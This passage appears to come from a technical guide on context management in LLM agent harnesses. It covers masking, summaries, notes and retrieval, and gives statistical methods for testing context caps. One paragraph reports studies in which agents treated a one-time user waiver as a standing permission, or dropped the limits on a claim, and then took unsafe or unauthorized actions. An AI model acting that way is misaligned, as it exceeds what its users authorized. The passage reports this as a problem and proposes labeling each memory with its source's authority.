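A harness can also mask old tool results first and write a summary only if the history is still too long. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this sequence in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built one harness and ran it with four open models: Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30B, 120B and 550B) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The agents attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens.

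The researchers compared five strategies. Without management, a run ended with an error when its history outgrew the window. The second strategy masked old tool results, and the third also stored the originals and gave the model a recall tool to fetch them. The fourth wrote summaries without masking. The staged strategy combined all three methods:

```
after each turn:
    add the new reasoning, action and observation to the history
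    if the model has asked for a stored result:
        put that result back into the history
    leave the system prompt, the task and the newest turns unchanged
    if the history fills 60% of the window:
        for each long tool result in the middle:
            store the original and leave a placeholder
        if the history still fills 85% of the window:
            summarize the oldest events in the middle
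```

The newest turns get up to 30% of the window, and the harness always keeps at least two of them. At each later cut, the model receives the previous summary and updates it. The summary prompt has headings for the goal, files, progress, errors and next step, but none for the user's rules. Rules in the opening task are safe because the harness leaves that task unchanged, but a rule given later could be lost.

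In the earlier example, where an agent adds 2,000 tokens a turn to a 128,000-token window, a harness that only summarizes would write its first summary at turn 53. The staged strategy starts masking at turn 37 and postpones the first summary to about turn 225. From about turn 128, however, the history stays above the soft threshold even after masking, so the harness masks another result every turn and invalidates the cache each time.

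The table gives the share of SWE-bench problems that Nemotron-3 550B solved.

| Window | No management | Masking | Masking with recall | Summaries | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Averaged over the four models, the managed strategies beat no management by 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench the gain shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8. Most of the benefit came from preventing overflow. Overflow ended 78.7% of the unmanaged SWE-bench runs at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000, but none of the managed runs.

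A last-N window would also have let those runs continue, so the comparison shows how much an agent gains by not stopping. It is not evidence that masking or summaries beat a plain recency window.

Context management didn't make up for a very small window. Under the staged strategy, Nemotron-3 550B solved 65.8% of problems with a 128,000-token window and 55.6% with a 32,000-token window. Most of that gap was gone at 64,000 tokens. The 120B model lost less than two points at the smallest size, so the small window hurt the stronger model in the family more.

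The managed strategies solved similar numbers of problems, and the staged strategy cost the least on average in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Fan and colleagues list only one input price for each model, so the comparison seems to leave out cache discounts, which would favour strategies that change the history less often.

The models rarely used the recall tool. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no agent called it, and average use fell from 0.54 calls per task at 32,000 tokens to 0.007 at 128,000. Masking with recall did better than plain masking in 15 comparisons, worse in 14 and equally well in three. The placeholders also included a reminder that agents could reread the file or repeat the command, which may have made recall unnecessary. An agent cannot recover a masked phone message or one-time code in these ways, so the results only weakly support deleting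 material that exists nowhere else.

The researchers ran each setting only once per task, and most of the differences between managed strategies are too small to rank them.

### Letting the model decide when to cut

A fixed threshold can force a summary in the middle of a repair, when the agent most needs the details. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose when to summarize. One tool replaces everything before a chosen point with a summary the model has written, and another replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The system prompt includes advice to summarize after finishing a substantial task and a warning that frequent rewriting breaks the cache.

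Seven models worked through three sessions of 101 to 115 user turns, both with and without these tools. The sessions mixed programming exercises with multi-step scientific coding problems, planted facts and standing rules. Without the tools, the full history accumulated in a million-token window. The table lists the self-managed result first, then the full-history result.

| Model | Cost per session | Scientific coding steps passed, of 80 | Largest context, in tokens |
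|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 / $8.37 | 77 / 80 | 77,000 / 244,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.03 / $7.30 | 71 / 72 | 90,000 / 289,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $31.61 / $60.39 | 71 / 76 | 90,000 / 293,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $19.46 / $19.14 | 70 / 69 | 151,000 / 337,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.50 / $5.37 | 65 / 73 | 202,000 / 333,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.71 / $2.72 | 50 / 49 | 339,000 / 417,000 |
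| Muse Wonder | $17.16 / $14.35 | 53 / 56 | 207,000 / 277,000 |

Opus, Sol and Astra summarized regularly and saved 31% to 48%. Fable also kept its context fairly small but saved nothing, largely because its cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price, compared with a tenth for Astra. Sonnet wrote summaries in one of three sessions, and Haiku and Muse Wonder never did.

On three harder sessions, Opus passed 39 of 51 items when it managed its own context and 35 when it didn't, and Sol passed 37 and 34. Fable did worse when it managed its own context, passing 31 items compared with 35. With three sessions per setting, these differences may be due to chance, and they don't suggest that an uncapped history is generally better or worse for accuracy.

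Busch and colleagues also compared their harness with others that summarize at a fixed size. With Opus, their harness cost 34% less than Claude Code set to a 200,000-token window, with about the same success. With Sol, it cost 16% more than Codex at that setting because Sol wrote long summaries. In one 212-turn session, their harness cost $26.29, while Codex cost $12.14. Designers who give a model these tools would therefore benefit from measuring cost as well as answer quality.

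Every self-managing agent remembered all the planted facts, far better than agents did in the tests of lost instructions. These agents used stronger models and had guidance to preserve the user's facts and rules. The rules were also easier to keep. One required a set line at the end of every reply, so any recent reply still in view could serve as a reminder, whereas a ban on deleting email leaves no such reminder.

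### Notes the agent writes for itself

Notes saved in files can remain available after the original information has left the context window, and even after the run ends. A Claude agent that Anthropic describes kept maps, tallies and battle strategies in files while playing Pokémon, and reread them after its context was reset. Another game-playing agent, in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), has one file for general knowledge and one for past events. After a reset, it sees all of the general knowledge but only a one-line summary of each past event, and it can open an event for details. Its instructions warn against saving facts such as its current position, which will be out of date when it next reads them.

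Fan and colleagues built a harness that keeps a plan as a kind of note. It prompts the model to maintain a to-do list and shows the current version before every turn. With a 128,000-token window, the list raised Nemotron-3 30B's SWE-bench score from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because without it the model tended to stop before editing anything. For the two strongest models, the list changed accuracy little but cut costs by about 30%, because they spent fewer turns rechecking finished work.

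Notes are risky when they record permissions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined notes that agents wrote after a user had waived a confirmation during a coding task. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes recorded the one-time request as a standing rule. If the café's owner says "no need to ask me about today's bread", the agent might write "owner doesn't want to be asked about bread orders". The notes also made unsafe actions more likely in everyday tasks unrelated to coding. Original transcripts aren't always safer. In some tasks with many steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely at about the same rate, 83%, whether it had read the note or the transcript.

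Recording who authorized something can help. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labeling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. For the bread order, the note could quote the owner's words with the date, to show that they applied only to that day.

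Notes also depend on the model that writes them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly rewrote its own memory, the choice of model largely determined how the memory deteriorated. Most failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

*Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, published by Slack in April 2026, describes the company's system for security investigations. A Director agent chooses the questions, Expert agents gather evidence and a Critic agent reviews their findings. An investigation can take hundreds of model calls, but the harness passes no message history from one agent's run to the next. The agents instead share the Director's journal, which has separate entry types for decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses. The Critic adds a scored review of the findings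 and a timeline of the events it considers credible.

The Critic can open the tool calls and results behind each finding. It rated 25.8% of 170,000 findings as speculative or misguided. A system that copied every finding into its notes unchecked would have carried many doubtful claims into later decisions. The Critic is also a language model, so its scores may be wrong. Slack doesn't report how the same investigations would go with a full history.

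### Retrieval from a stored log

With retrieval, the harness doesn't have to guess in advance what the agent will need. Retrieval could also save many tokens. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that, in the runs it analysed, agents later used only 27% of the tokens in their tool results and never used 36% of the results. The harness can store a long result in a file and show the model only a short description or a table of contents. But the agent must then open the file when it needs it and find the right part.

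*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can reduce accuracy. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. In one version, the program's report went straight into the context, shortened if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could read any part of the report.

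With the table of contents, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9. GPT-5.2's drop could have been due to chance, so the researchers took its completed simulations and continued each one both with and without the table of contents. With the calculation held constant, accuracy was 9.4 points lower when the agent had to retrieve the report. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable net loss.

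The GPT agents never opened the report in 42% to 60% of runs. They had usually calculated the right value, but they answered from a second file that they had asked the program to create, which held the same value with more digits. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 and got the question wrong.

Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source did. They then almost always read it, and when they had seen the right value, they chose the right answer about 99% of the time. This instruction also raised GPT-5.4's score by about eight points, so that model had been losing correct answers too, even though its total score hadn't fallen. Including reports directly in the context whenever they fit worked nearly as well for the two models tested.

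These questions depended on the last digit, so the size of the loss won't carry over to most work. But the cause could arise wherever an agent has both an original document and its own version of it. If the café agent has an invoice for £48.60 and a note that reads "milk, about £50", it may pay the wrong amount without opening the invoice.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's harness loads a file of standing instructions at the start, and the agent searches for other files when it needs them. Searching takes longer than reading material already in the context, but the agent gets the current version of a file instead of an old copy.

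### Choosing an addition

Anthropic matches summaries to long conversations, notes to projects with clear milestones, and sub-agents to research that can proceed in parallel. Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Choosing a method by the kind of work helps with the overall design, but a single job can lose several kinds of information, and each may need a different remedy. For each item the window drops, the designer can go down the table and stop at the first question whose answer is yes.

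| Question about the missing item | Addition | Café example |
|---|---|---|
| Does another system hold the current value? | State record that the harness refreshes before each decision | Stock level, open orders |
| Can software calculate it from the log? | State record with the calculated figure | Change in the milk price over six months |
| Did a person say it, and does the wording bind the agent? | Pinned text with its date and author | "Ask me before changing supplier" |
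| Does it refer to an earlier message? | Both messages, pinned together | The three delivery plans and "go with the second" |
| Is it a long result that the agent may need again? | Placeholder and a stored original | The supplier's catalogue |
| Is it a lesson, a failed attempt or a reason for a decision? | Short note with the evidence | "Orders without a delivery slot fail; tried Monday" |
| Is it general background to unfinished work? | Summary | Progress in comparing three suppliers |

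The permission filter has to cover these additions too, including any stored log that the agent can search.

An agent that keeps older information in several places may read different versions of the same fact. A summary might still list an order as open after the state record shows it has arrived. The system prompt should therefore rank the sources, for example by putting the supplier's system above the agent's notes and the owner's pinned words above any summary of them.

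## Testing whether a cap harms decisions

A designer who has chosen a rule, a size and some additions doesn't yet know whether the agent decides worse with them than with its full history. Published results can't settle the question, because they vary so much between models and tasks. The designer has to test the cap on the agent's own work, in roughly this order:

1. Choose the measures, and decide how large a loss is acceptable.
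2. Collect tasks whose later steps depend on earlier events, and reserve some for a final check.
3. Run each task with the full history and under each candidate cap, more than once.
4. Compare the settings task by task.
5. Replay single decisions to find out which missing item changed them.
6. Plant facts at known distances to see how far back the agent can use them.
7. Sort the remaining failures by cause.
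8. Keep the logs needed to repeat the test after a change.

### What to measure

Measuring success only on the tasks an agent declares complete can hide the harm from a cap, because it leaves out runs that hit the step limit. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with a memory budget of 4,000 tokens. With all but one of the rival methods, which included truncation and masking, between 55.4% and 85.7% of runs ended at the step limit. In 90% of the failures, the agent kept repeating logins and rereading documentation. With the paper's own method, only 23.8% of runs reached the limit. Yet when agents using those rival methods declared a task complete, they were right about as often as agents using the paper's method.

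For each run, the harness should therefore record success, rule violations, repeated calls, calls the environment rejected, total calls, cost and how the run ended. Rule violations need a separate count because an average could let a few cheap runs offset a payment to the wrong person.

Ordinary code should check the results where it can, because language models used as judges can disagree. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared ways of giving an agent its past and used language models to grade the answers. With nine weeks of history, one judge model scored a layered memory system above the full history, while a judge from another model family scored it below.

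The tasks must also be ones where a cap could harm decisions. Busch and colleagues rejected a test of independent questions, each answerable with a single command, because every harness scored near the maximum and no method of shortening the history could have changed that.

### Running the settings side by side

Each task should start from the same state in every setting, with the same model version, tools and step limit. Alternating the settings is safer than running one this week and the other next week, because a provider may change the model in between.

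One run per setting is rarely enough to tell whether a cap harms decisions. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents managed a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although the simulation used the same random seed each time. Someone who ran the model only once under each of two caps might have mistaken such a difference for an effect of the cap.

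Repeated runs also show when an agent has become less dependable. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 168 AppWorld tasks twice with the model MiniMax-M3. The two versions with shortened history had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| What the agent sees | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
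| Newest part only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 74.4% |
| Summary of older history | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |

With the full history, 16.6% of tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other. That share rose to 21.4% with the recency window and 23.8% with summaries. The window lowered success from 95.6% to 92.1% on easy tasks and from 75.4% to 33.3% on hard ones, a difference that the average doesn't show.

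A designer who tries several caps and keeps the best will partly be selecting for luck, so it helps to reserve some tasks for checking the choice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, adjusted how a harness handled history using one set of tasks, then checked the result on others. In one round with GPT-5.6 Luna, the change raised the score on search questions by 10.5 points on the tuning set but lowered it by 6.1 points on the reserved set. The two sets together had only 174 questions, so chance may explain part of both figures.

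### A paired comparison of 500 tasks

Suppose a designer runs 500 tasks once with the full history and once with a cap.

| | Solved with the cap | Not solved with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with full history | 300 | 40 |
| Not solved with full history | 20 | 140 |

The agent solves 340 tasks (68%) with the full history and 320 (64%) with the cap, a loss of 4 points. The 440 tasks with the same result in both settings don't help to tell which setting is better. If the cap made no difference, each of the other 60 tasks would be equally likely to favour either setting, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability that 60 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20:

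p = 2 × [C(60,40) + C(60,41) + ... + C(60,60)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0135

Here C(60,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 60, and the factor of 2 covers splits in either direction. A result this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the cap probably does harm. The size of the harm is less certain. The standard error of the difference is

√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0154

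which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. If the designer had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, this test wouldn't settle whether the cap is acceptable.

With 50 tasks and the same rates, four tasks would favour the full history and two would favour the cap. The calculation then gives

p = 2 × (15 + 6 + 1) / 64 ≈ 0.69

With six disagreements, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all six go the same way, and with five or fewer it can't fall that low. A test of 50 tasks would detect this 4-point loss only about 5% of the time. A test of 500 tasks would detect it about two-thirds of the time, and reaching 80% takes a little over 600. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a cap is safe, as the wide confidence intervals in the JetBrains study also showed.

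A test on a modest number of tasks can establish little. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) ran 120 formal verification tasks with and without its memory method. Seventeen tasks succeeded only with the method, and 11 succeeded only without it. The success rate was 5 percentage points higher with the method, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.34, which is too high to rule out chance.

Repeated runs don't count as extra tasks, so five runs of 100 tasks are not equivalent to one run of 500. The designer should average each task's results before comparing them. It also helps to look separately at the tasks that ran long enough for the cap to drop something. If 200 of the 500 tasks were this long and accounted for an overall drop of 4 points, the cap lowered the score on long tasks by 10 points and didn't affect the short ones.

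### Replaying a decision

A paired comparison can show that a cap does harm without showing which missing item is responsible. To identify the item, the designer can take a decision from the log, change one item in the text the model read and ask the model to decide again. A model's answers vary between runs, so the designer should sample several for each version of the text.

The café agent's duplicate milk order makes a simple case. Suppose the designer samples the Wednesday decision 20 times with each of three texts:

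| Text the model reads | Orders more milk |
|---|---|
| As capped | 18 of 20 |
| With the open order restored | 1 of 20 |
| With an irrelevant line of the same length added | 17 of 20 |

The open order changed the decision, and the irrelevant line shows that the extra length alone did not.

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, ran this test on four models. In one task, the agent alternately stored a value and recalled an earlier one, while the harness cleared the context at every step and showed only the four newest results. When a recall step needed a value that had dropped out, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Restoring the value raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length lowered it to 0%. The effect was so clear partly because the task only required repeating a value. In a second task, where the models had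 to find the largest of several numbers, restoring the missing number raised accuracy from 64.2% to 100%. This gain was smaller because the models could often answer correctly without the missing number.

The reverse test removes an item that the model did see. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned to the agent, continues the run from there, and repeats this for every document in every search. A run with eight searches needs 80 replays, so a designer with a limited budget might start with the decisions on which the capped and uncapped runs disagreed.

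A replay can stop after one decision or continue to the end of the task. Stopping after one decision takes less compute and is safer, because the harness never carries out the sampled action. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions at each decision point and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the distribution of choices shifted from the one under the full history. When an older summary replaced the early history, the shift was 0.149 if the most recent history was kept word for word, 0.233 if it was also summarized, and 0.289 if it was left out.

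A changed choice isn't necessarily a worse one, however. To measure the consequences, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, restored the state of the apps at 197 points where a summary had replaced the history. From each point, they ran the agent to the end of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. The summary reduced the success rate at 47 points, but by more than half at only 11. It lengthened the rest of the run at 151 points, usually by a few steps.

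Of the 47 harmful summaries, 27 came from runs that had originally succeeded, and most summaries in failed runs didn't affect success. A designer who examines only failed runs would miss many harmful summaries and blame some harmless ones. Nine runs on each side are too few to distinguish a small effect from chance, so the 11 large drops are more reliable. The same method works for a recency window if the designer restores the dropped turns instead of the text that a summary replaced.

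Continuing a run requires an accurate copy of the agent's environment, and saved copies can contain errors that are easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so every restored run should have matched the original. But the saved copies left out the position of the random number generator, and 9 of the 24 runs diverged when tools failed 5% of the time, as did 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving that position removed every divergence.

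The restored copies had all agreed, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed the fault. A replay test therefore needs a control in which the designer replays the run unchanged and compares the result with the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed earlier replay methods for agents and found none that reported how often such a control matched the original.

Editing the record also doesn't undo the agent's actions. If the café agent has already ordered milk twice, deleting the second order from its history doesn't cancel it with the supplier, and the next reading from the supplier's system may contradict the edited text. To find out what would have happened without the mistake, the designer has to restart the agent from a point before it.

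### Planting facts at known distances

Replays cover decisions that the agent has already made. To test how it handles older facts, the designer can plant a fact in the log and later give the agent a task that depends on it. For a window of 20 events, the fact might be 5, 15, 19, 21, 40 or 100 events back. If accuracy drops sharply between 19 and 21, the window is the cause. If accuracy declines gradually inside the window, or in runs with the full history, the model has trouble using older text and a larger window won't help much.

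The total context length should stay the same however far back the evidence is, or the effect of distance can't be separated from the effect of a longer context. *BioMem* (2026) keeps the length constant by moving irrelevant sessions from one side of the evidence to the other. In its test, the accuracy of A-MEM, a memory system that retrieves stored items, was above 81% when the evidence was up to 26,000 tokens back and 76.7% in the farthest group, at up to 42,000 tokens. Another system, LightMem, showed no consistent trend with distance. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) also found lower accuracy in data analysis when a request depended on a more distant turn, but it grouped existing requests by distance, so the requests that reached furthest back may also have been harder in other ways.

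A plain recency window lowers accuracy much more sharply. When Mehrotra and colleagues stored 16 values and asked models for them in arbitrary order, accuracy was 99.7% with the 16 newest results in view and 9.2% with only the two newest. The models still recalled nearly every value that remained in view.

The task shouldn't reveal that it depends on a stored fact. *DolphinBench* (2026) gives the example of asking which messaging platform a team uses, which reveals what the agent should look for. In its own tests, the agent instead has to post an update in the team's channel. The designer of the café test could record that the supplier is closed on the 14th and later ask for a delivery that week.

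Each planted fact also has to be necessary and sufficient for the agent to succeed. DolphinBench accepts a test only if an agent completes it with the relevant history and fails without it. Lencevicius made a similar check before the main experiment. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 160 trials when the fact appeared beside the question and in 19 of 160 when it was withheld, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

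### Finding the cause of a failure

Widening the window helps only if the agent failed because it never saw a fact it needed. It may instead have seen the fact and ignored it, or used it and still made the wrong decision.

| Cause | Evidence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact was never shown | It is absent from the exact text the model received, and restoring it corrects the decision | A wider window, pinning or a state record |
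| The fact was shown but not used | It is in the text, but removing it changes nothing; repeating it beside the question corrects the decision | Less irrelevant text, or the fact repeated near the decision |
| The fact was used wrongly | The decision changes when the fact does but is still wrong, even with only the necessary facts in view | Calculation by software, a check on the action or a better model |

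*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) checked whether the needed fact reached the model in each of 300 questions. It did not in 52.7% of them, and in another 12.7% the model received the fact but answered wrongly. The answering model, FLAN-T5-large, is small and old, so a current model would probably make fewer errors when it has the needed fact.

One missing fact can cause many later mistakes. In a 64-step run by Mehrotra and colleagues, each step added earlier results to a new number. The agent made 19 errors where it lacked an earlier result and another 26 where it added correctly but used an earlier result that was already wrong. Designers should therefore diagnose the first error in a chain, since fixing it may also remove the later ones.

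An agent can also fail to see a fact when there is no cap. In *LiveGeo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find places and plan trips in simulated versions of six real cities while traffic, opening hours and other conditions changed. The harness kept the full history, but the agents had to check for changes themselves. Nine models each attempted 149 of these tasks three times in each of two settings, for 4,023 runs per setting. One setting contained only changes related to the task, and the other also included unrelated changes.

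Only 14.1% of runs in the first setting and 11.8% in the second observed every necessary change. Among those runs, 36.4% and 38.6% reported the changes correctly but still decided wrongly. These two figures are shares of the runs that saw everything. As a share of all runs, they come to about 5% in each setting (0.141 × 0.364 is 0.051). The published figures imply the following breakdown of the fully informed runs in the first setting:

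| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the changes correctly | 40.3% | 36.4% |
| Did not report them correctly | 2.8% | 20.5% |

The 20.5% probably includes many runs in which the agent overlooked what it had seen. The 36.4% is harder to classify, because an agent can mention a road closure in its answer without accounting for it in its plan. A replay with the closure removed would show whether the closure had influenced the decision.

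Zhou and colleagues also measured how much success fell when agents had to discover changes themselves. Three models succeeded in 21.9% of tasks when the world stayed the same, 16.3% when it changed and the researchers supplied every necessary event, and 7.2% when the agents had to discover the events. Having to discover the events therefore lowered success by about 9 points, and having to deal with the changes lowered it by nearly 6. A designer testing a cap can add a similar setting that supplies every fact the cap removed. If success returns to its full-history level, the missing facts explain the loss.

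### When to test again and what to log

The clearest reason to repeat the test is a change of model. With MiniMax-M3, summaries beat the recency window in Min and colleagues' AppWorld test, 71.4% to 63.7%. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, the window beat the same kind of summary, 58.3% to 46.1%. A designer who chose summaries for MiniMax-M3 and then switched to Kimi-K2.7-Code would have had the worse method.

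Changing the harness can matter as much. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64.6% of a set of software tasks in OpenCode and 55.8% in Codex, while GPT-5.6 Luna solved 22.1% in OpenCode and 44.3% in Codex. One sentence in the system prompt can also alter the effect of a cap. When Lencevicius added a sentence inviting GPT-6 Luna to repeat anything that should be carried forward, its success rate on facts that had left the window and could not be looked up rose from 7.5% to 28.5%.

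The designer should also retest when the agent gets new kinds of tasks, busier sources of events or longer jobs. In *Ground Truth First*, the full history matched or beat every memory system over a short period. Over nine weeks, no approach was clearly the most accurate, and the layered system cost about half as much to read per question.

To make a retest or a replay possible, the log should contain:

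- the model version, harness version, system prompt and cap settings for each run
- the exact text of each call, or the list of entries it included and left out
- every tool call and result with its time, and the result's length before and after any cut
- tokens read, cached and written
- the way the run ended, and any correction a person made
- for orders, payments and other consequential actions, the state of the outside systems at that moment

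These records may contain more sensitive data than the agent itself can see, so they need access rules of their own.

The designer can then keep testing while the agent is in use. Each week, the harness could have the model repeat 100 consequential decisions with the full history and record the new answers without acting on them. A person would review only the decisions that changed. If none of the 100 shows harm from the cap, the true rate could still be about 3%, so the designer should combine several weeks of results before relying on them. Any case in which the cap caused harm can become a permanent task in later tests.
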